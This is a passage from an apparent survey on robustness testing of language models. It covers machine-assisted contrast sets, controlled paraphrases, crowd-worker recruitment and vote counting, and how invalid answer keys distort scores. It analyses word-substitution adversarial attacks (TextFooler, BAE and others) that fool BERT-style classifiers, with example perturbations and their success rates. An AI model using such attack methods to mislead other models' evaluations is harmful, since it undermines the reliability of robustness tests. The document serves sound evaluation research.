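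Some of the failures are debatable too. The instructions defined a failure as an answer that was very likely false, yet the examples include the bot's opinion that the best band is "probably Radiohead". Users marked other cases "not sure", such as a negative rating for "She is an illegal immigrant." A generator can produce any number of such sentences, but they are of little use until someone decides what the right answer is.

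### Editing with suggestions at hand

People can also make the edits themselves, using machine suggestions. Max Bartolo and colleagues have proposed generative assistants that offer text to crowd workers. Dixit and colleagues tried a version that finds existing sentences instead of writing new ones. It searches several million pieces of text for passages that resemble the seed but would have the opposite label. GPT-3 then uses words from these passages to edit the seed in the fully automatic version, while people did the editing in the crowd study.

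The study used 200 inference items. In one condition, the editor saw only the premise and hypothesis and had to change the hypothesis so that the label flipped. In the other, the editor also saw the three best passages from the search. Dixit and colleagues compared the results on self-BLEU, which is high when an edit shares many word sequences with its original, and edit distance, which is higher when more of the text has changed.

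| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.313 | 0.092 |
| Edit distance | 0.484 | 0.765 |

Dixit and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made people's edits more diverse, but both measures compare an edit with its own seed. They show that the assisted editors changed more of each sentence, though the edits could still have resembled one another. The larger changes are a disadvantage for a contrast set, in which edits should be small.

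The two sets of edits also came from different kinds of editors. Crowd workers made the unassisted edits, but those who saw the suggestions did poor work, so the researchers replaced them with graduate students in computer science. The form with the suggestions also told editors to be creative and not to rely on negations or antonyms. The students' skill or these instructions could explain the whole difference, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the suggestions.

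### Controlled paraphrases

A machine can write all the paraphrases while people specify the kind of change and check a sample. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues call their version of this method AUGMENT in *Say It Another Way* (2025). They object to asking a model for paraphrases without specifying the kind of change, because the results may not resemble how people write to chatbots, and a drop in accuracy does not show which feature of the wording caused it.

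Chataigner and colleagues chose five changes: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed written rules for each change and produced up to five paraphrases per passage, ranked from best to worst. The researchers wanted the changes to reflect real users, but they had no large collection of users' messages, so they took the rules from linguistic research. The five changes are plausible examples of how people's writing varies, but the study does not measure how often users write in these ways.

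Three automatic filters then check each paraphrase:

- Instruction adherence: did the model make the requested change and no other? Grammar-tagging programs and classifiers decide this.
- Similarity: does the paraphrase mean the same as the original? A program that compares sentence meanings must give it a score above 0.75.
- Realism: would someone write this? A small language model measures how improbable it finds the text, and the filter rejects a paraphrase that is more than 2.5 times as improbable as the original (twice for formal style).

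The first paraphrase to pass all three goes into the test. If none passes, the original stays, which reduces the measured effect of a difficult change.

Annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases of passages from BBQ, a test of social bias, to see how well this works. Two people judged each paraphrase, and a third broke ties. In the table, kappa is the agreement between the first two annotators, given first for GPT-4o's paraphrases and then for DeepSeek's. The next column is the share of paraphrases that people accepted before any filtering, with the two generators weighted by how many paraphrases each produced. Precision is the share of paraphrases kept by the filters that people accepted, and recall is the share of acceptable paraphrases that the filters kept.

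| Change | Kappa | Valid before filtering | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.76, 0.92 | 70% | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Synonyms | 0.23, 0.16 | 70% | 66.6% | 90.6% |
| Active or passive | 0.51, 0.33 | 37% | 42.6% | 72.4% |
| Formal style | 0.79, 0.75 | 90% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| African American English | 0.45, 0.59 | 75% | 82.7% | 76.5% |

For prepositions, the filters remove most of the bad paraphrases. For synonyms, they appear to make the results slightly worse, since the paraphrases they accept are valid slightly less often than the unfiltered ones. For example, DeepSeek described a family with young kids who needed a new roommate as having "young offspring" and needing "a novel lodger". Grammar rules cannot catch this, because every replacement is the right part of speech. The researchers also tuned the filters on the human judgements, so the filters may perform worse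 on new text.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard here. The annotators' agreement on synonyms was little better than chance. Two of the three were not native speakers of English, and none had expertise in African American English. For that dialect, the realism filter did more harm than good, perhaps because its language model assigned low probability to the dialect itself.

### What the paraphrases revealed

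Chataigner and colleagues tested nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on BBQ and eight MMLU subjects. Averaged over all five changes, accuracy moved by at most 2.2% of its original value, and unrestricted paraphrases had similarly small effects.

The averages hid some larger changes. Llama 3 8B's score on BBQ changed by only 0.12% overall, but it rose by 1.92% with formal wording and fell by 1.60% with synonyms. The largest effects were in single categories. A conference poster by Chataigner and colleagues shows that, on questions about disability, switching between active and passive voice lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 7.34%, while free paraphrasing lowered it by 3.49%. In one item, two people enter a lawyer's office, one of them in a wheelchair, and the question is who was unable to understand the discussion. The passage doesn't say, and the model correctly answered that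 it could not tell. When the passage was reworded to say that the office "was entered by two people", the model chose the man in the wheelchair.

That finding is useful for one item, but the general pattern is harder to trust. The filters handled the active-passive switch worst, and more than half of the accepted paraphrases failed the human check. Most of the errors in this category were extra edits, such as added synonyms, rather than changes of meaning. The correct answer therefore probably stayed the same, but the switch may not have caused the drop.

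The MMLU results are weaker. Six of the nine models scored between 23% and 28% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%. Chataigner and colleagues tested each of the five changes on each model for a consistent rise or fall in accuracy. Two of the 45 results were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. On BBQ, 16 of the 45 were significant, so the models seem to respond to some of the changes there. Here too, many answers can change while the average stays steady, as Chataigner and colleagues point out, but that wouldn't show that formal English helps or that synonyms hurt.

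### Which changes need a human check

Checking every candidate would use up much of the time that the machine saves. *Adversarial GLUE* had annotators vote on its machine-made candidates, but a tester with less money has to choose which ones to check. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, propose choosing by the kind of change made to the input.

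Moradi and Samwald wrote programs that make 14 kinds of changes to text. Seven alter characters, such as by inserting or swapping letters, and they argue that these can run unattended because readers still understand a sentence with a few typing errors. The other seven alter words. Repeating a word or using the wrong verb form ("What do a barometer measure?") seldom affects the answer, but some of the others can change it. For those, someone has to check that the text still makes sense and the label still fits, and correct the label or discard the item if not. Three changes seem to have needed this check: deleting a word, adding or removing a negation, and replacing words with synonyms. They used only 200 altered texts for each of these three.

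The AUGMENT figures broadly support sorting changes this way. A tester could accept formal rewrites with almost no checking, rely on the filters for prepositions, and spend the annotators' time on synonyms and active-passive switches. But annotators agree least on the changes that most need checking. Their agreement on synonyms is so low (a kappa of about 0.2) that one more opinion does little to establish whether a change is acceptable. The tester may do better to define "acceptable" more clearly or to leave the change out.

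The distinction between letter changes and word changes is also too simple, because a one-letter error can produce another real word, as some did in WikiTypo. Whether a change is safe also depends on the task. Changing the tense of a verb hardly matters when a model sorts questions by topic, but it can reverse the answer when the question is which of two events came first. It therefore makes sense to check a small sample of each type of change on the benchmark being used, and to use the error rates to decide which types need full checking.

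### Whether suggestions narrow the search

A common worry about all these arrangements is that people will stop looking for faults themselves once a machine suggests some. A tester who picks from a list may never think of a fault that is not on it.

The CheckList study is the best evidence on whether machine suggestions widen the range of what people test, because it included an unaided group. It suggests that machine suggestions add little. Unaided participants each covered about three capabilities and rarely went outside the same four. Participants given a list of capabilities chosen by people each covered seven or eight, and as a group they covered all ten. Adding machine-suggested words made almost no difference to the range.

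In the AdaTest++ study, users created 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped. The two users with the most topics had relied heavily on the generator, and several users found new lines of enquiry in suggestions they had requested for another purpose. Unaided ideas could also be accidental, as when one user began with arithmetic because a child's mathematics textbook was lying nearby. But some variety was inevitable because half the users tested one model and half tested another. The study also had no unaided group, so it is unclear how many topics users would have found alone.

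Rastogi and colleagues saw some users look only for evidence of failures they already suspected. One user who suspected bias against Mormons asked the generator for sentences showing such bias, but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether the word "Mormon" alone affected the rating. Two users who believed the bot could not do arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. The generator made this easier by supplying whatever the user asked for. A tool could counter it by proposing some tests that might prove the user wrong.

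Generators also produce some kinds of edits more often than others. Among roughly 9,500 edits to inference items, GPT-3 used negation 1,400 times when it worked from the seed alone, and 691 times when Dixit and colleagues gave it words from the retrieved passages. Chataigner and colleagues' filters put most of the unrestricted paraphrases under synonyms or formal style and very few under prepositions, though the filters make enough mistakes that this is only a rough guide. A person choosing from such a list would see many versions of the same idea.

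People also repeat themselves. Dixit and colleagues measured how strongly single words predicted the label after adding edited film reviews to the originals. "Great" scored 19.4 as a predictor of a positive review with the crowd workers' edits from Kaushik and colleagues, and 11.2 with edits from GPT-3 using retrieved words. Labeling errors may explain part of this gap, since about 40% of the machine's labels were wrong and wrong labels weaken any link between words and labels.

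None of these studies measures anchoring directly. That would require randomly assigning similar people to work with or without suggestions, then comparing their edits with one another instead of with the seeds.

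## Who is recruited to write and check variants

Every source of variants depends on people to write the edits, choose the rules, or read a sample of the output and decide whether the answer key is still right. Researchers disagree about who these people should be.

Gardner and colleagues want the people who built a dataset to write its variants. Dataset builders know best which abilities the dataset should test and which inputs lie outside its scope, which is hard to explain to crowd workers. Writing the variants also takes only a fraction of the effort of building the dataset. Ideally, the builders would publish both together, committing in advance to what a model must do to show the intended abilities.

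This argument is convincing for edits aimed at a dataset's hidden patterns. The people who rearranged events in DROP had to know that its questions tended to follow the order of the text. But anyone who reads well can turn a negative film review into a positive one. Kaushik and colleagues rejected only about 2% of their crowd workers' revisions.

A dataset also has few authors. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets should fill gaps caused partly by the writing styles of small groups of annotators, yet one person edited their whole grammar set.

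General expertise in language processing doesn't always make people better at fooling a model. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people tried to fool a sentiment model by replacing single words without changing the meaning. Academics with experience in the field succeeded less often than crowd workers, perhaps because they found fewer weaknesses or because they were stricter about preserving the meaning.

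### A recruitment protocol

Projects that use crowd workers try to ensure quality through screening, training and independent checks. Most recruit on Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where researchers pay people to do short online tasks. A full protocol has seven steps, but few projects use them all.

1. Decide who may apply. For the word-replacement study, writers needed more than 1,000 completed tasks, an approval rate above 98% and a location in Canada, the United States or the United Kingdom.
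2. Write the instructions. Participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* read that a program had replaced some words in some of the texts. The researchers avoided technical terms and gave no hint of how the program chose its replacements.
3. Give training items with feedback. For *Adversarial GLUE*, each checker labelled 20 unaltered items and saw the correct answer after each one.
4. Set a pass mark. Those checkers had to get 85% of the training items right, or 17 out of 20.
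5. Start the real work, and keep testing whether people are paying attention. The checkers who passed received variants in batches of ten. Many surveys also include attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", and the Prolific participants in step 2 had to pass two of them.
6. Ask other people to verify the result. Five checkers labelled each *Adversarial GLUE* variant.
7. Settle disagreements. The researchers dropped a variant if fewer than four of the five checkers agreed or if the majority chose a different answer from the original one. Kaushik and colleagues instead settled disputes over their inference pairs themselves.

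Writers need a different kind of training from checkers. The 43 crowd workers in the word-replacement study practised on three easier tasks before attempting the real one. They first wrote film reviews with a given sentiment, then wrote reviews intended to fool the model, and then replaced words in existing reviews without any restrictions. In the real task, they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar. Each stage involved four texts.

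### What screening misses

Approval rates are a weak filter because researchers reject very little work. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined the records of 408 Prolific workers and found that researchers had approved about 99.7% of their submissions. A threshold of 98% therefore excludes only people whose work researchers reject unusually often.

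Dixit and colleagues had to replace the crowd workers in one half of their editing experiment, and they blame the lack of a qualification test. They had required only a 90% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks. Workers in the other half, who edited without retrieved passages, met the same requirements, and the researchers kept their work. A screen that is good enough for a simple editing task can therefore fail for a more complicated one. The form may also have contributed to the problem, since it included a warning of a penalty for making no changes, which encourages any change at all.

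A qualification test measures the relevant skill directly. Of the 100 workers who tried each task for *Adversarial GLUE*, 70 qualified to judge film reviews but only 33 for MNLI, a test of natural language inference. Without the test, most of the people judging MNLI variants would have been unable to reach the pass mark on the original items.

But 20 items are too few to separate good workers from mediocre ones. Someone who gets 80% of such items right in the long run has a 41% chance of scoring at least 17 out of 20, and someone who gets 90% right has a 13% chance of failing. Some of the people who pass will therefore have been lucky. When the researchers gave the qualified MNLI workers 100 new items, their average accuracy was 80.4%, below the mark they had all reached in training. A longer test would reduce this problem, as would mixing a few items with known answers into the real work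 and dropping anyone who keeps getting them wrong.

### Why checkers should not see the seed

Writers are poor judges of their own variants because they already know what they intended to say. In the word-replacement study, the researchers told writers to preserve each review's sentiment, but independent raters agreed that they had done so in only 58% of the edits that fooled the model. The researchers recruited these raters from a different platform, with one group of 120 to judge sentiment and another to judge naturalness, so that judging naturalness could not affect anyone's rating of sentiment. On average, 3.55 people rated each text.

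A checker who has seen the seed has a similar problem. One attack algorithm used for *Adversarial GLUE* took the question "What people who you've never met have influenced your life the most?" and changed "influenced" to "infected". Someone who has just read the original will probably assume "infected" is a mistake and answer as if the question still said "influenced". The model is given only the altered question, so the answer key should match how a careful reader would interpret that question alone.

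Some judgements require both versions of a text, such as whether an edit introduced a grammatical error. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* had each participant first judge five altered and five original texts, with no two versions of the same text among them. Participants saw originals beside their altered versions only in the last part, where they judged whether the meaning had been preserved.

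### How many votes

Suppose each checker gives the right answer with probability p, and the checkers' mistakes are independent of one another. The majority of three checkers is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The qualified workers for RTE, another inference test, averaged 85.8% on new unaltered items. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three workers should be right about 94.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 97.7%.

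Real votes are less accurate than the formula predicts. *Adversarial GLUE* measured both the average accuracy of single workers and the accuracy of their combined vote on 100 items per task. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the single-worker figures. All figures are percentages.

| Task | One worker | Actual vote | Three independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 89.2 | 95.0 | 96.8 |
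| Duplicate questions | 86.4 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Inference (RTE) | 85.8 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 85.6 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 80.4 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

The researchers do not report how many workers voted, but if there were more than three, the shortfall is even larger. With only 100 items, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but all five go in the same direction. The likely reason is that extra votes correct careless mistakes but don't help when many workers miss the same item because its wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

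The number of votes a tester needs also depends on how many candidates have wrong keys. Suppose a task has two possible answers, checkers have the same 85.8% accuracy, and a variant is kept only if the vote matches its key. If one candidate in ten has a wrong key, 1.8% of the kept variants have wrong keys with a single checker, and 0.6% with a majority vote of three. One or three votes are therefore enough for careful edits by trained writers.

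If half of the candidates have wrong keys, which is possible with some machine paraphrases, 14% of the variants accepted by a single checker will still have wrong keys, compared with 5.5% of those accepted by a majority of three. Requiring four matching votes out of five reduces this to 0.2%. The stricter rule also discards about 15% of the sound variants, which matters little if a program can supply more. These percentages assume that checkers make mistakes independently, so the true error rates will be higher.

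### Habits of prolific writers

Crowdsourcing doesn't guarantee a wide range of writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets with known writers for each item. In one of these, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. Researchers often cause this imbalance by picking a few good workers and giving them most of the work.

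Geva and colleagues first trained BERT to recognise a dataset's five most productive writers from the text of their items. It did this well for CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, and poorly for MNLI, with scores below 0.5. They then tested whether BERT could answer questions written by people whose work was missing from its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of the five groups of new writers than for random questions. The results for the other two datasets were mixed.

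To check whether the new writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers removed the questions of each of the five most productive writers in turn from the training data, then put 10% to 30% of them back. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. A few examples of the writer's style should not have helped so much if the questions had been hard for some other reason. On MNLI, which has over 400,000 items, putting examples back made almost no difference.

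Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items. This advice matters less for current language models, because testers usually don't train them on the benchmark's own training set. An uneven split of the writing still matters in a test, because if one person wrote a quarter of the variants, that person's favourite edits account for a quarter of the score. Testers can limit the number of variants per writer, as the word-replacement study did by giving each writer four reviews, and can report the model's accuracy separately for each writer.

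### Answers written by a language model

Some workers now have a chatbot do the task. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Summarising is more tempting to hand to a chatbot than most tasks, and newer measurements vary greatly.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants, all with approval rates above 98%, about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, had used a language model for at least one written answer. They could not confirm these suspicions, and their counts include people who used a model only to polish their English. Even so, detection errors alone are unlikely to explain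 such a large difference between the platforms.

Sehgal and colleagues observed crowd workers' use of ChatGPT more directly. They matched chat histories shared by 408 workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions the workers made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The 5% of workers who did so most often accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

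The 1% figure is probably too low for people who write variants. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and editing a text takes longer than answering most survey questions. The researchers also saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. But weekly ChatGPT users may rely on such tools more than other workers do.

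Even a little chatbot use by checkers can be particularly damaging to a robustness test. If a checker pastes each variant into a chatbot and an edit misleads it, the checker may reject a sound variant, and the test then loses the items that models get wrong. Two checkers who consult the same chatbot also no longer judge independently. Multiple-choice questions don't prevent this, since about half of the assisted submissions on Prolific involved a choice, a rating or a short exact answer. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions.

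Researchers who rely on their own impressions to tell whether crowd workers used a language model will miss some cases and accuse some honest workers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing answers from a language model. Most of the 44 judged by a style that seemed typical of AI, and only nine had workers who admitted using one.

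Forbidding workers to use language models may help a little. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use one, none appeared to, but so few did without the request that the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers. Workers also risk little by breaking a ban. In studies that explicitly prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision, and the researchers had paid for all of them. Because a few workers submit most of the assisted work, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across studies. Recording keystrokes and limiting how much any one person contributes would also help.

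### When the task needs a specialist

Approval rates and attention checks do not show whether someone can read code. *ReCode* (2022), a robustness test for models that write code, recruited software engineers through a strict Python coding interview. The researchers then defined each point on the rating scales and held trial rounds. Agreement among the engineers (kappa) was 0.52 on whether a change had kept the meaning, but only 0.36 on whether the result looked natural. The researchers attribute the lower figure to differences in taste.

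Annotators also disagreed in other code studies. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), five professional developers judged each change, and for about a fifth of the changes, at most three of the five agreed on whether the code looked natural. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), two annotators rated 300 pairs of original and altered prompts, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. They rated nearly all the originals as natural, and kappa, the agreement statistic, tends to be low when one verdict is so common. They also saw the two versions together, which made it easier to notice what had changed.

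Mathematicians are scarce, but checking a math problem takes fewer people than checking a yes-or-no question. If two people solve a problem separately and both get 1/36, they are very probably right, because different mistakes rarely lead to the same fraction, whereas two people answering a yes-or-no question will often agree by luck. Using one solver besides the writer, as in Huang and colleagues' study, is therefore reasonable, as long as that person solves the problem before seeing the writer's solution.

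In medicine, a crowd worker may accept "severe chest pain" as a paraphrase of "acute chest pain", but to a doctor "acute" means that the pain began recently or suddenly. Asking five crowd workers instead of one would not catch the mistake, because lay readers share it. A clinician therefore has to decide which edits preserve the answer, though crowd workers can still check for typing errors and clumsy sentences in text written for patients.

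People qualify to write or check variants in a dialect through long experience of using it, which a short test written by outsiders cannot measure. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* recruited people with different levels of English (59 limited, 183 professional and 136 native or bilingual) to learn how a realistic mix of readers would react. Such a mix suits that purpose but cannot establish whether a sentence is good African American English. Chataigner and colleagues' three annotators had no expertise in that dialect, so even perfect agreement among them would have been weak evidence that its speakers would write the paraphrases the annotators accepted.

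## Whether a changed input still has the answer it is scored against

How far outdated answer keys distort a model's score depends on three quantities. Let v be the share of variants whose key is still correct and a the model's accuracy on them. Let b be the share of the other variants on which the model's answer happens to match the outdated key. Then

measured accuracy = v·a + (1 − v)·b

Suppose a model answers 90% of the seeds and 88% of the valid variants correctly, so its true loss is two points. If 28% of the variants are invalid and the model gives the outdated answer to a fifth of those, it scores 0.72 × 0.88 + 0.28 × 0.20, or about 69%. Its measured loss is then 21 points, 19 of which come from outdated answers in the key.

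A model that ignores the edits scores higher than one that reads more carefully. If it gets 80% of the seeds right and gives the same answers on their variants, it scores 80% regardless of how many variants are invalid.

Knowing v is not enough to correct the score, because b is usually unknown. With a measured accuracy of 69% and v at 0.72, the accuracy on valid variants could be anything from 57% to 96%. It is safer to keep v very close to 1. The error in the score is (1 − v)(a − b), so in this example, if 1.5% of variants are invalid, the score falls by a full percentage point. Most published validity figures are much lower than 98.5%. They include 58% for people's successful word replacements and 86% for Wu and colleagues' edited paragraphs, though GPT-5 accepted 99.8% of the *Brittlebench* items it judged.

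Searching for failures also raises the share of invalid variants. Suppose a program makes 1,000 variants, of which 50 are invalid. A model that answers 90% of the valid variants correctly and matches the outdated answer key on 20% of the invalid ones will fail 95 valid variants and 40 invalid ones. If the program keeps only these failures, as an attack algorithm does, the invalid share rises from 5% to about 30%.

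### What the 90% figure counts

*Adversarial GLUE* tried to solve this problem by running the attacks and then filtering their output. It used 14 methods for five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. Five methods misspell or replace words, three rewrite a sentence's structure, and two add distractions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The other four supply items that people wrote for earlier tests or generated from their own templates.

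The attacks targeted three models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models. Word-level variants then had to pass four filters:

1. A variant made against one model must also fool the other two.
2. The attack must have changed no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five crowd workers must choose the same answer.
4. That answer must be the original one.

According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but the results in its appendix differ. The table shows the percentage of word-level variants that each filter removed, averaged over the five attacks.

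| Task | Did not fool all models | Too many changed words | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another answer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Inference (RTE) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

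The first two filters, which are automatic, removed 77% to 85% of the variants before anyone judged them, somewhat more than the 60% to 80% given in the paper's text. Human judges removed only 10% to 14%.

Failing the first filter doesn't show that a variant is invalid, since a valid one may fool BERT and not RoBERTa. The filter probably favours invalid variants. If an edit reverses the correct answer, every competent model should change its prediction, and the filter will count that as fooling all three. The second filter is also a doubtful guide to validity, because in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave a text the expected label.

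A fairer estimate uses only the variants that workers saw. Workers kept 29% to 47% of these, depending on the task, and chose a different answer for another 18% to 31%, which are clearly invalid. Fewer than four workers agreed on the remaining third to half. These are harder to interpret because nobody put unaltered items through the same vote. The qualified MNLI workers got 80.4% of unaltered items right. If their mistakes were independent, at least four of five would choose the right answer on only 75% of unaltered items, so the vote would reject a quarter of them even if every label were correct.

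The type of attack affects acceptance as much as the task does. People accepted 46% to 78% of the variants they reviewed from TextBugger, which makes typing errors, and 22% to 43% of those from TextFooler, which swaps synonyms.

Some bad items passed all the filters. In one example from the paper, the original questions were whether one can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and whether one can learn it at 24, so they were not duplicates. A rewriting program changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The models then answered that the questions were duplicates, which was correct for the new pair but was scored as a mistake.

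The paper also reports human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished benchmark, but this figure comes from comparing one randomly chosen worker's answers with the majority answers of the same five workers. Since an item was kept only if at least four of the five agreed, the figure could hardly have fallen below 80%.

### The items that skipped the filters

The next table gives the benchmark's 2021 results for four models, in per cent. The first row is a plain average over the five word-level attacks.

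| Source of items | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed words | 39.8 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Rewritten structure | 44.9 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| Added distractions | 24.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| CheckList (negation, order in time) | 16.3 | 37.8 | 69.0 | 45.1 |
| StressTest (reasoning with numbers) | 23.2 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 52.1 |
| ANLI (inference pairs written to fool models) | 13.5 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 22.8 |
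| AdvSQuAD (misleading sentences) | 10.5 | 35.1 | 52.6 | 54.4 |
| Whole benchmark | 33.7 | 50.2 | 56.8 | 60.9 |
| Original GLUE tasks | 85.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 92.7 |

*Adversarial GLUE* concludes that models are most vulnerable to human-crafted examples. The raw scores support this for most of the models, although T5 did better on the CheckList items than on any word-level attack. But the comparison is unfair because the human-crafted items came from other datasets, rather than being edited from GLUE seeds, and test other skills, such as arithmetic. Nobody knows how the models would have done on unaltered versions. In addition, the people who wrote the ANLI pairs tested them against a model as they worked and kept going until it failed.

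The researchers did not put these items through the filters either, because they considered them valid by definition or because crowd workers had checked them in the original projects. They treated the added distractions the same way. Together the two groups make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or 35%. The sources on which the models did worst are therefore largely ones that did not go through the five-person vote. Some of their answer keys may be wrong, and we can't tell how many from the low scores.

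### What 378 readers made of altered reviews

Unlike the vote, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* has a baseline. Its 378 participants marked original and altered reviews as positive or negative. The reviews were of films and businesses and up to 50 words long, and nine word-replacement attacks produced the altered versions.

Participants gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered reviews. The paper infers that the attacks changed how people understood the other 28.14%, but participants also gave an unexpected label to 11.22% of the original reviews. The attacks can therefore account for only the difference, about 17 percentage points.

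The formula for measured accuracy also applies to human readers, so v can be estimated from this excess. If the attacks had fully reversed the sentiment of the invalid reviews, readers would match the old label on only about 11% of those reviews, and 78% of all the altered reviews would be valid. If readers instead couldn't tell the sentiment of the invalid reviews and had to guess, they would match the old label on half of them, and only 56% of all the altered reviews would be valid. The true share is probably between these two figures.

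The average also covers very different attacks. The second column shows how often participants gave the expected label, and the third shows how often they thought a computer had altered the text.

| Attack | Expected label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
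| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |

For the first four attacks, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. BAE and CLARE did little better than chance. Like BERT-Attack, they use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence. "Good" and "bad" fit most of the same gaps, so the result can be fluent but mean the opposite of the original. Kuleshov's texts kept their labels but looked artificial, while BAE's aroused less suspicion than those of most other attacks but were among the least valid. A tester who checks only whether variants read well will therefore miss the worst fault, which is that a text no longer matches its label.

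Across all nine attacks, participants judged 60.33% of the changed texts to be computer-altered. In the texts they suspected, they correctly identified 45.28% of the replaced words. They also rated the changed texts less clear than the originals, at 2.60 compared with 3.44 on a four-point scale.

One of the paper's findings about grammar looks like a mistake. It reports that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they had noticed errors. But the printed question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that the reader saw no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as noticing an error, then readers were more suspicious of texts they found ungrammatical, as expected. They suspected 73.0% of those texts and 44.6% of the ones they found correct.

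### Tightening the constraints

A tester can also try to prevent invalid variants from being generated. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the TextFooler attack's changes preserved the meaning of a review, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28, below the researchers' threshold of 4 ("agree"). In one film review, the attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

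They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It searches for edits in the same order but requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new text. It also rejects any swap that adds an error a grammar checker can detect. They chose both similarity thresholds from people's ratings. The table shows the results against BERT in 2020.

| Dataset | Attack success, original | Attack success, strict | Meaning preserved, original | Meaning preserved, strict |
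|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The figures do not quite establish Morris and colleagues' conclusion that models are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar, because strict thresholds remove good candidates along with bad ones. If most of the successful attacks lost to these thresholds had been invalid, readers should have rejected most of TextFooler's reviews, but in the later study they gave 85.9% of them the expected label. A large part of the fall in success rate must therefore come from having fewer words to try. The strict attack's success rate is better read as a lower limit on how often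 a valid synonym swap can fool the model.

On short film reviews, removing the word threshold alone raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, and removing the sentence threshold alone raised it to 28.7%. Removing only the grammar check left success almost unchanged, at 11.6%.

TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and mutates its best attempts. The difference arose because TextFooler's looser constraints allowed worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, the older search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with loose constraints, and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones), though it needed over 40 times as many queries. Attack success rates are therefore comparable only between attacks that apply the same constraints.

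### Why one attack gets such different marks

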